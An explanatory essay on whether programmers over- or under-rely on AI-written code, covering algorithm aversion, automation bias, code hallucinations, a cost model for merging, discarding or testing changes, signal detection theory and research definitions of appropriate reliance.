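# Do programmers trust AI-written code too little or too much? Algorithm aversion, automation bias and how to detect misplaced reliance

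## Two opposite errors in using AI-written code

Programmers now get a lot of their code from AI systems and have to decide each time whether to keep it. They can err by rejecting code that would have worked or by keeping code that doesn't. Psychologists studied both errors long before language models wrote software. They use "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject a machine's advice and "automation bias" for the tendency to follow it without checking.

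Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself, to correct how the checkout rounds sales tax. The agent changes three files, but the developer remembers losing an afternoon to AI-written code that called a nonexistent function, and deletes the changes without running them. Many programmers have similar memories. *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (Willison, 2025) describes developers who lost confidence in the whole tool after finding one invented function in the output of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that writes the code.

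Whether the deletion was a mistake depends on whether the code worked, which the developer never found out. Code is sound if it does what the task requires, by whatever standard the person judging it has set, and faulty if it does not. The developer can keep or delete either kind, which gives four outcomes.

| | Developer keeps the code | Developer discards the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Code is sound** | Correct acceptance | False discard |
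| **Code is faulty** | False acceptance | Correct discard |

The table is a simplification, since developers often keep half a change or repair it before keeping it. It also differs from the scheme that researchers on AI advice tend to use. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a version in which people first answer a question alone and then see the AI's answer. Over-reliance means giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and "incorrect self-reliance" means sticking to a wrong answer when the AI had the right one. That scheme cannot measure reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start. A developer who hands a job to an agent usually has no version of their own to compare, so it makes more sense to start from the state of the code.

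### How AI code reaches a developer

A program is a set of written instructions that a computer carries out. Programmers name stored values (variables) and reusable pieces of code that each do one job (functions). They also install packages, which are bundles of code that others have published in public registries.

AI tools supply code in two main ways. A completion tool suggests the next few lines as the programmer types, somewhat like predictive text on a phone, and the programmer presses a key to accept them or keeps typing. A coding agent takes an instruction in ordinary language and delivers a whole change, often across several files. Programmers using an agent decide less often whether to keep the code than those using a completion tool, but they have far more to read each time.

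In a team, the change usually becomes a pull request, a proposal to alter the shared codebase. In code review, another developer reads it and then merges it, sends it back or closes it. Both errors can happen at this point. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how reviewers handle AI-authored pull requests, warns that over-reliance may lead reviewers to approve plausible code with too little scrutiny, while under-reliance may lead them to reject useful work despite sufficient evidence.

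Reviewers can use compilers and automated tests to find some errors. A compiler translates code into a form the computer can run, and it stops with an error if the code breaks the rules of the language or, in most languages, uses a name that was never defined. Python and JavaScript programs typically run through an interpreter, where an undefined name causes an error only when the program reaches that line. An automated test is a small program that runs the code on an input with a known answer and reports any mismatch. For the checkout, a test might enter a £10 item taxed at 20% and check that the tax is £2.

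### Where the two ideas come from

Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice from a machine that one would accept from an equally good or worse human source, often after seeing the machine err. The idea grew out of research on forecasting and clinical prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing human judgement with statistical formulas in predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas predicted more accurately. Robyn Dawes and others later found the same in clinical diagnosis, yet people still preferred human forecasters. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named this preference and, in five experiments, traced part of it to people's reactions to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. Their everyday example is a driver who abandons the usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes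 late. Most people would dismiss that mistake, but many would hesitate to use a satnav again if it had made the same one.

In the forecasting studies, the formula was better than the people, so avoiding it was an error. Nobody can assume the same about an AI's next pull request, so a developer who distrusts AI code may be right. Even discarding a good change does not prove aversion. To call the developer at the online shop averse, we would have to know that they would have evaluated the same change fairly if it had come from a colleague with the same track record.

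Automation bias is following a machine's output, or failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, instead of checking for oneself. This line of research began with cockpits and control rooms. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automated aids created opportunities for error. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, operators supervised a simulated industrial process, and their trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent it seemed to them. A reviewer who checks AI code carefully but still misses a fault makes a false acceptance without showing automation bias.

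In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called the two errors misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

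### Invented names and silent faults

Hallucination in code means code that refers to something that does not exist. For example, a line might multiply a price by the variable `tax_rate` when nothing in the program defines it. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a similar case from a real patch, which used an invented constant (a named value that never changes) called `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) gives examples of invented functions and packages. One model, writing in Java, used `CompletableFuture.delayedRun`, a function that Java's standard library does not contain. When the researchers asked for help with the JavaScript package `dotenv-vault-lite`, which nobody had published, 16 of 17 models treated it as real. One supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip.

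Some researchers use "hallucination" far more broadly. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) reports that the field has no accepted taxonomy, and describes classifications that include code that runs but doesn't meet its requirements, and code that opens a security hole. Dasu and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if a perfect debugger couldn't repair the code without replacing the thing it refers to. By this test, an off-by-one boundary in a sorting routine is an ordinary error, because the algorithm is real and the repair is small, but importing a package that doesn't exist is a hallucination, because the import has to be removed. The narrow meaning is useful here because invented names and other faults are discovered in such different ways.

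Most invented names cause an error almost at once. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucinated library features by the error each one triggers, such as a missing module or function. In its tests of six models, mostly older ones, these features appeared in 8.1% to 40% of responses. Static checkers, which examine code without running it, caught 14% to 85% of them, depending on the model and the set of problems. After a manual review of 600 cases, the paper concludes that no static method could plausibly catch more than about 77%. Running the code is therefore the better check. Willison points out that many agents now run their own code and correct the errors they find.

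Other faults produce no error message. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, give an example of wrong logic in an assertion, a line of code that checks whether a result has some required property. The assertion is meant to check a function that looks for two numbers in a list that are closer together than a given distance. To avoid comparing a number with itself, it skips any pair whose values are equal. This works on most lists, but if a list contains 5 twice, the assertion skips that pair even though the two numbers are close, and so it can reject a correct answer.

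A security hole can be just as hard to notice. Code that pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command works for honest visitors but lets an attacker run their own commands on the database. A misread requirement is even harder to notice. The agent at the online shop might write clean code that never crashes but rounds the tax once per order when the law requires rounding it per item. A compiler finds none of these errors. A test finds them only if somebody thought to check for them, and an agent that misread the requirement may well write tests that match its misreading.

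Dasu and colleagues measured this split, using a wider definition of hallucination that includes false claims about what code does. Of 2,542 hallucinated responses, 47% installed, imported or called something that does not exist, so they would fail early. Another 43% used only real parts and could run without errors, so running the code could leave the hallucination undetected. The only sign of it was a false comment, name or explanation. Most of the requests were deliberately impossible and all the models were open-weight (anyone can download them), so the figures do not represent everyday programming.

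Fear of hallucination is thus a weak reason to delete a change unread, because running it would usually have shown within a few minutes whether last spring's problem had come back. However, a quick trial may not reach the branch of the program that contains an invented name. Invented packages are worse, because an attacker can register the made-up name so that the install succeeds and delivers the attacker's code. The name may also already belong to a real package. One model recommended `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files, but the package of that name in the public registry is unrelated. A past invention is also some evidence about the model that produced it. Across the 17 models, those that fabricated more on impossible requests also fabricated more on solvable ones, with a correlation of 0.64. This is a reason to check the same model's next change more carefully, but it is much weaker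 evidence about a different model or about silent faults.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behavior, and it depends not only on trust but also on workload, time pressure, confidence in one's own skill and the effort of doing things another way.

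People can trust an automated aid too little and still follow it when it is wrong. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes students who did a simulated flying task with an aid whose directives were right 94% of the time. The students guessed that it was right about 82% of the time. They also knew that their gauges and other instruments were always accurate. Yet on the six occasions when the aid contradicted the instruments, they followed the aid 3.92 times on average.

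Surveys of developers show a looser version of the same pattern. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), only 44.5% of respondents mostly or completely trusted unmodified AI code, and 89.8% said they always or often verify it, more of them by reading (78.1%) than with automated tests (46.0%). One interviewee still admitted to occasionally pushing AI code through without adequate review. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found that trust rises with use, though not strongly, so some heavy users may trust their tools rather little. These results are all self-reported, and a questionnaire about trust cannot establish which error a developer makes. That requires examining which code the developer kept.

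### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between how often a person expects the code to be wrong and how often it is wrong. Discrimination is the ability to tell sound code from faulty code, whatever one's general level of trust. (Lee and See call something close to it "resolution".) Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, show how far apart the two can be: a system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated and has no idea which answers are wrong. The same goes for people:

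A developer correctly expects 30 of every 100 AI changes to be faulty, but every change looks equally risky, so the developer discards 30 at random.

Out of 100 changes, that developer discards on average 21 sound ones and keeps 21 faulty ones. This means 42 of the 100 decisions are wrong, even though the discard rate equals the fault rate.

Someone who can only partly tell right answers from wrong ones also has to reject many right answers to avoid most of the wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that answers 25% of questions wrongly and whose confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one about 71% of the time. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. They studied language models answering factual questions, but a reviewer who was no better at telling correct code from incorrect code would have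 to reject a similar share of correct code for the same reduction in errors.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers to quiz and exam questions were to be correct. People who saw the models' default explanations overestimated the answers' accuracy, and they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. The study used models that are now old, and its questions were not about code.

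Signal detection theory provides a way to measure discrimination separately from a general readiness to accept. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to AI advice by treating the acceptance of correct advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. With H and F for the two rates, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, the usual formulas are:

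- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means the person does no better than guessing, and a negative c means they have a bias towards accepting the code. The bias reflects their decision threshold, which is how strong the signs of a fault must be before they discard the code.

In Kaufman and Murali's main experiment, 86 Python programmers accepted 74% of correct assertions and about 51% of incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. The pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.6, which indicates a weak ability to tell right from wrong, and a c of roughly −0.3, which indicates a lean towards accepting. Telling these programmers to be more suspicious would raise c without changing d′, so they would reject more of the incorrect assertions but also more of the correct ones.

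## When discarding AI code is the right decision

A developer who discards mostly sound AI code isn't necessarily too distrustful. Whether discarding it is right depends not only on the fault rate but also on how much harm a fault would do, how long the code takes to write by hand, how often the developer's own code is faulty and whether there is a good way to check the AI's code. Suppose one AI change in ten is faulty and a developer deletes every change unread. Nine in ten of those deletions discard sound code, but the developer may well be right if the changes are to a hospital's dosing software. Deleting every change would be harder to justify for a throwaway prototype with the same fault rate.

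### The costs of merging, discarding and checking

A simple model puts all of this into hours. It needs seven quantities:

- e: the AI's fault rate
- u: the developer's own fault rate, meaning the share of their hand-written changes that are faulty
- W: the hours it takes to write the code by hand
- L: the hours lost if a fault ships
- v: the hours it takes to check the AI's code
- h: the share of faulty changes that the check catches
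- r: the share of sound changes that the check wrongly rejects

Merging unread costs nothing if the code is sound and L hours if it is faulty, so over many similar changes it costs eL on average. A developer who discards the code has to write it, and then runs the risk of their own faults. Call that cost D. Checking first always costs v. If the code is sound, the check may still reject it, and the developer pays D for nothing. If the code is faulty, the developer pays D when the check catches the fault and L when it doesn't. The average costs are therefore:

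- merge unread: eL
- discard unread: D = W + uL
- check first: v + (1 − e)rD + e[hD + (1 − h)L]

Discarding AI code unread is better than merging it unread when W + uL is less than eL, or equivalently, when e is greater than u + W/L. The AI's error rate, e, must therefore exceed the developer's, u, by more than W/L, the writing time as a fraction of the damage.

Suppose an AI gets 10% of changes wrong, while a developer gets 5% wrong and takes two hours to write each one. If a fault leads to 20 hours of extra work, merging the AI's code unread takes less time on average than discarding it and writing the change by hand, as long as the AI's error rate is below 0.05 + 2/20, or 15%. If a fault leads to 100 hours of extra work, that limit falls to 7%, and discarding the code takes less time. The two options take the same time when a fault leads to 40 hours of extra work.

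For checking by reading, the experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues supplies h = 0.49 and r = 0.26, though its participants judged single assertions and half of them were wrong. For a good test suite, assume h = 0.9 and r = 0.02. The average costs per change, in hours, are:

| | A fault costs 20 hours | A fault costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Merge unread | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Discard unread | 3.0 | 7.0 |
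| Read first | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Run a good test suite first | 1.0 | 2.3 |

When a fault would take a long time to fix and there are no tests, deleting the code takes the least time on average, even if it has a 90% chance of being sound. Deleting the same code when there is a good test suite wastes almost five hours every time.

Reading the code first can be worse than deleting it unread, because this kind of reading provides so little information. Of the changes that pass it, 7.1% are still faulty, and if each fault takes up 100 hours, a change is worth merging only when its risk of being faulty is below 7%. Even a change the reader approves of is slightly too risky to merge, so the half hour of reading could not have improved the decision.

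When a fault takes up 20 hours, reading fails for a different reason: it takes longer than the time it saves. Reading a change takes thirty minutes, but the resulting discards save only about eight minutes per change on average. Only 17% of the changes the reader rejects are faulty, so five in six of these discards are false discards. They are still correct decisions by the rule, because 17% is above the limit of 15%. Without tests, reading is the option that takes the least time overall only when a fault takes up between about 31 and 62 hours.

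### How good does the check have to be?

The table rests on an optimistic assumption about the test suite, since only about 1% of the changes that pass it in the model are faulty. Real tests can be much weaker. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents try to fix real problems in open-source projects. Of 14,446 patches (proposed fixes) that passed the benchmark's own tests, a strengthened set of tests rejected 18.6%. Tests can also reject sound code. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks from the same benchmark that one leading model did not consistently solve. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the problem description had material flaws.

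The conclusion also holds for a weaker test suite. If the tests wrongly reject only 2% of sound changes, they need to catch 39% of faults to do better than discarding at 100 hours a fault, and 33% to do better than merging unread at 20 hours a fault. The low rate of wrong rejections makes a big difference. A reader who caught the same 49% of faults but wrongly rejected only 2% of sound changes would reduce the total time at 100 hours a fault from 7.6 hours to 6.1, which is less than the total for discarding.

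A team without good tests might use another AI as the reviewer. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, set to high effort, caught 30 of the wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones, at about 12 cents a review. With those rates in the model, and ignoring the developer's time, the team loses about 1.2 hours at the lower stakes and 5.3 at the higher. Both losses are smaller than those from merging, discarding or reading the code.

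These figures may be too high or too low. Tests had already missed these faults, so they were probably harder to find than most. On the other hand, an exploratory analysis found that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Two of the three researchers also work for a company whose software uses AI reviewers in this way. More broadly, Bhati questions how much independent evidence one model's approval of another model's change provides.

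A check may also take more than half an hour. According to Bhati, the author of an average change at Google spends about an hour actively working on it between sending it for review and submitting it, not counting the reviewer's time. Practitioners quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain that AI code takes longer to review because they have to reconstruct what it was meant to do. Raising v to an hour adds half an hour to both kinds of checking. Testing still comes to the fewest hours at both stakes, but reading at 20 hours a fault now comes to 2.9 hours, barely less than discarding.

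Research on AI advice outside programming points the same way. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. In the paper's example, if an AI only says that a maze has a solution, a person has to solve the maze to check, but if it draws the path, anyone can check it quickly. In the five experiments the paper lists where explanations allowed this kind of checking, people using the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. The check only works in one direction, since an illegal path does not prove that the maze has no solution. Tests are also one-sided, because a valid test that fails proves the code has a fault, but a pass does not prove it has none.

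### What the model assumes

The model uses the same L for human and AI faults. That may be wrong, because a developer who wrote the code can probably repair it faster than one who merged it unread. If an AI fault took up 30 hours and a human fault 20, merging unread would take up 3 hours on average, the same as discarding.

It also assumes that hand-written code doesn't go through the test suite, which is unfair to the developer. Suppose the tests catch 90% of the developer's faults too, and each one takes two hours to repair. If a fault the tests miss takes 100 hours, discarding the AI's code then takes about 3.1 hours instead of 7, and testing it takes about 1.8. Testing the AI's code still takes less time, but by a much smaller margin.

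Another simplification in the model is that rejected code is worth nothing. In practice, the developer can often send the error message back to the agent and get a corrected version within minutes. The loss from a caught fault is therefore smaller than in the model, which favours checking the code over discarding it unread.

Finally, e has to be the fault rate for the kind of change at hand. An overall rate of 10% might combine routine changes that are faulty 2% of the time with difficult ones that are faulty 30% of the time. At 20 hours a fault, a developer who has no useful way to check the code should merge the routine changes and discard the difficult ones. An organisation that looked only at the overall rate would conclude that the developer discards too much. The model also uses only averages, so a small company that could not survive one very bad fault has good reason to be more careful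 than the model implies.

### Signal detection theory

The cost model takes h and r as given. Signal detection theory explains where they come from. It describes an observer who must decide from unclear evidence whether something is present. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In code review, the reviewer is trying to detect a fault.

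A reviewer judges how suspicious a change looks from details such as an odd condition or a missing case. Faulty changes look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some sound changes look strange. Whatever threshold the reviewer sets for discarding a change, they will catch some faulty changes and reject some sound ones. The share of faulty changes they discard is the hit rate (h in the cost model), and the share of sound changes they discard is the false-alarm rate (r).

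Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspiciousness of faulty code and that of sound code. It is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely the impressions vary within each group. The threshold, written c, is the position of the reviewer's line relative to the midpoint between the two averages. If both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, the earlier formulas for d′ and c apply, with h and r in place of H and F.

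A positive c is "conservative", in the wording of *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), and for a reviewer looking for faults it means discarding only on strong signs. (The earlier calculation counted accepting correct code as the hit. Counting discarded faulty code instead leaves d′ the same but reverses the sign of c.)

The assumed test suite distinguishes correct code from faulty code much better than reading does, with a d′ of about 3.3 compared with about 0.6. Their thresholds are nearly the same (c is about 0.4 for the tests and 0.3 for reading), so almost all of the difference between the two methods comes from discrimination.

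In Shen and colleagues' tests of AI reviewers, more effort improved one model's discrimination but mostly shifted another's threshold. When Claude Opus 5.5 went from low to medium effort, it caught 11 more wrong patches and rejected no more correct ones, raising its d′ from about 1.1 to 1.6. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 8 more wrong patches after the same change, but it also rejected 5 more correct ones. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of patch barely changed, from 58.1% to 58.2%, so it had mostly become more likely to reject patches. If we counted only the wrong patches caught, both models would appear to have improved.

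#### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on how common faults are and what the two errors cost. Suppose a reviewer notices some sign in the code. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often that sign appears in faulty code than in sound code. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for the ratio at which an observer should act. For code, the reviewer should discard when the ratio exceeds:

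(odds that the code is sound) × (cost of a false discard ÷ cost of a false acceptance)

Each cost here is measured relative to the right decision about the same code. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the formula with separate values for all four outcomes. This matters for code because even a correct discard has a cost, D, since the developer has to rewrite the code. A false discard costs D, because keeping sound code would have cost nothing. A false acceptance costs L − D, because correctly discarding the code would still have cost D.

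With a 10% fault rate, the odds that a change is sound are 9 to 1. At 20 hours per fault, the critical ratio is 9 × 3/17, or about 1.6, so the developer should discard code only when it shows signs that are at least 1.6 times as common in faulty code as in sound code. At 100 hours per fault, the ratio is 9 × 7/93, or about 0.7, so the developer should discard even code that looks slightly better than average.

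People usually adjust their thresholds too little. Meyer and Kuchar describe many experiments in which observers moved them less than the odds and stakes required, a pattern called "sluggish beta" after the symbol for the critical ratio. It appeared in factory inspection, dental image reading and military target detection. A developer with the same habit would be too strict with throwaway scripts and too lenient with payment code.

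Correcting the threshold would help only a little. If each fault takes up 100 hours, a reader with a d′ of 0.6 who chose the ideal threshold would reduce the time lost from 7.6 hours to about 6.8, by discarding 63% of sound changes along with 83% of faulty ones. This is only slightly better than deleting everything unread. The test suite reduces the time lost to 2.3 hours.

Adding a weak reviewer to a strong check doesn't help much. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that a person with a sensitivity (d′) of 1, using an aid with a d′ of 2, could reach at most about 2.06, even with ideal use of both. People who give the aid too little weight do worse than the aid alone. The calculation assumes that the person and the aid are looking for the same thing, so someone who reads code after a good test run is more useful looking for problems the tests cannot cover, such as a misread requirement.

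### Four reasons for discarding that look like aversion

A developer might discard sound AI code for at least four reasons other than algorithm aversion, and a manager who sees it happen may mistake any of them for aversion.

The developer may be wrong about the fault rate. If each fault takes up 20 hours, a developer who believes that the AI gets 20% of changes wrong will delete its changes unread, because 20% is above the limit of 15%. The decision follows correctly from the belief, but if the true rate is 10%, deleting takes an average of one hour more per change than merging. Reliable figures on past faults might correct this calibration error.

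Those figures would not help a developer who knows the rate exactly but can't tell which changes are faulty. Given 100 changes, 10 of them faulty, a reader with the rates from the table discards about 28, of which 23 are sound. Such a developer needs a better check or more time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* proposes that scepticism about AI code makes people review it more deeply, which catches more problems but takes longer. If so, some distrust could improve discrimination while increasing v. However, the theory is based on what practitioners write about their work, not on measurements of their reviews.

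A developer can also have accurate beliefs about AI code and spot faults reasonably well, but use a threshold for discarding it that doesn't fit the harm from keeping bad code and the time lost by discarding good code. A developer who moves from banking software to internal tools may keep discarding code at the slightest doubt. Incentives can have the same effect. If a company blames developers for outages and never notices the hours they save, a fault harms the developer more than the company. The developer's threshold then makes sense given the blame they face, and lecturing them about AI accuracy is unlikely to change it.

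The fourth explanation is that programmers can have reasons other than faults to discard code. The code might work but ignore the team's style, or closely match code whose licence the company cannot accept. A junior developer might want to write it by hand to learn how. A maintainer may not want to be responsible for code that nobody on the team understands. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-authored pull requests, respondents discussed whether the submitter disclosed the use of AI, whether a human had validated the code and who would own it after the merge. The questionnaire mentioned low-effort AI contributions and stricter review criteria, which may have prompted some of the answers. The survey also relied on reviewers' own accounts and did not observe their behaviour.

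The cost model can include these reasons. Let M be the hours of restyling and upkeep that come with keeping a change, whether sound or faulty, plus the value in hours of what the developer would have learned by writing it. The limit becomes u + (W − M)/L. At 20 hours a fault, an M of just over one hour makes discarding a better choice than merging. A study that scores every discard of working code as an error would misclassify this decision.

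A developer who discards AI code for any of these reasons shows aversion only if they would have kept the same code from a colleague with the same record. Aversion may still influence these reasons, for example if the developer assumes the AI is worse than its record suggests, or needs less evidence to reject its code than a colleague's.

### How researchers define appropriate reliance

Researchers who study AI advice call getting this decision right "appropriate reliance", but they disagree about what the term means. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views.

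Ten of the experiments used the "traditional view", in which people should accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. This is easy to score, but it judges decisions by their outcomes. Fok and Weld call it outcome-graded reliance and object that people can't know whether they are relying appropriately until afterwards. They imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told them apart beforehand. Similarly, a developer who merges a well-tested change that turns out to contain a rare fault has made a false acceptance but not necessarily a bad decision.

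An outcome score can also rise without any improvement in people's judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. If most advice is correct, accepting more of it will raise this kind of score.

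Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI when it is expected to do better than the person. This is fairer to someone who made a sensible choice and was unlucky. But it compares only expected performance, and if performance means accuracy, it leads to the wrong choice in the example above. The developer's code is sound 95% of the time and the AI's 90%, so by that measure the developer should write everything by hand. That ignores the two hours it takes to write each change. At 20 hours a fault, writing by hand would take an hour longer per change on average.

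Ten more experiments used a view introduced by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. It builds on the answer-first scheme described earlier and turns it into two rates:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer

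In their experiment, 200 people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without explanations, participants had a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 72%, meaning they mostly stuck to their own answers, whether right or wrong. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance to 39% without significantly changing relative self-reliance.

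The two rates separate mistakes that a single accuracy score would combine, but they weight every error equally. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. Their participants did not meet this standard. Someone who sensibly accepted everything from a nearly perfect AI would also fail it, because they would only match the AI.

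The third view, which Raees and Papangelis call dominance, classifies reliance by whether the AI's influence made the final decision better or worse. Only two experiments used it. The choice of view can change how the same behaviour is classified. If a person and an AI both start with the wrong answer and the person keeps it, this counts as over-reliance under the traditional view and as detrimental reliance under the dominance view. Schemmer and colleagues leave the case out because the person and the AI agreed from the start.

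Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, come closest to the cost model. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. A person's shortfall from this ideal then has two parts. To separate them, the researchers calculate the best payoff anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person did:

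- reliance loss: the gap between the ideal payoff and this best payoff, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely
- discrimination loss: the gap between this best payoff and what the person actually got, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases

The loss from each kind of mistake is divided by the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain over always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. The result is the share of the possible benefit lost to that kind of mistake.

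The distinction changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The AI's explanations had not measurably improved their results, and Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so warning participants to trust it less would have left most of the problem in place.

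Payoffs in this framework can reflect that some faults do much more harm than others. But the framework leaves out the effort of getting the information (v in the model), so it can't be used to judge whether a developer should have checked. Its decision-maker also chooses between two finished answers, whereas a developer can repair the code or ask the agent to try again.

It also requires the person to answer before seeing the AI's version, as do Schemmer and colleagues' method and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review. For the code in the example, this would take the developer two hours, after which they would have little reason to use the AI's version.

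## What people do after seeing a machine make a mistake

The developer at the online shop deleted a change because earlier AI-written code had wasted an afternoon. Some people give up on a tool even faster. In the 2024 blog post *GitHub's Copilot lies about its own documentation*, a user describes asking the coding assistant GitHub Copilot a question about itself and getting a false answer. It was their first exchange, and the user asks why anyone would trust the tool again. Psychologists have mostly studied this reaction with forecasts, because they can measure exactly how wrong the machine was and how wrong the person would have been.

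### The forecasting experiments

Dietvorst and colleagues had people forecast things such as how well students admitted to a business school would do there. They randomly assigned one group to make practice forecasts and learn how close they had come, another to watch a statistical model do the same, a third to do both and a control group to do neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay in the next round would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's (their own, in most of the experiments).

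People who had watched the model were less confident in it and chose it less often, even if they had seen it forecast better than the human. Someone who expects a model to be nearly perfect should think less of it after seeing its errors, but these participants had also seen that the human did worse. The researchers' explanation, as in their satnav example, is that people lose confidence more quickly in a machine than in a human who makes the same mistake.

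In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether people would use an imperfect model more if they could adjust its forecasts. Participants predicted school students' results in a maths test and could use a model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they could not change its forecasts, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose to use it, and they forecast better as a result. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seem to have needed only a little control over the result.

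Programmers can nearly always edit AI code, so they probably reject it outright less often than the 2015 experiments suggest. But this prediction extrapolates from studies of forecasting, and a small edit can break a program, while moving a forecast by two percentiles changes it only slightly.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite of algorithm aversion in six experiments. In one, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw another estimate and could then revise their own. Everyone saw the same estimate, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. Participants also gave more weight to algorithms when predicting the popularity of songs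 and whether two people would be attracted to each other.

### Why the findings conflict

One difference between the studies is that Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make errors, while Logg's mostly had to judge an algorithm without knowing its record. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of seeing errors in a call-centre scenario. People relied about equally on a human and an algorithm whose work they had not seen. Once they had seen the adviser err, they relied less on the algorithm than on the human, but this difference disappeared if the algorithm visibly improved over time. Coding tools usually improve through new releases, so a developer who gave up on an earlier model won't see the improvement.

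A visible error doesn't always put people off. Leffrang's doctoral dissertation, *Imperfections of Machine Learning* (2025), describes an experiment in which 87 people repeatedly forecast river levels. They did not start avoiding the algorithm right after a bad forecast, and over time they took more of its advice. In another experiment, 115 people estimated the market values of footballers. A single large error led them to take more advice over time than repeated small errors did. Developers may likewise forgive a tool that once produced nonsense more easily than one whose code always needs small fixes.

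Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues offered people a choice between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. People tend to favour their own judgement over anyone's advice, so a programmer who replaces AI code with their own may be acting on that preference rather than on distrust of AI.

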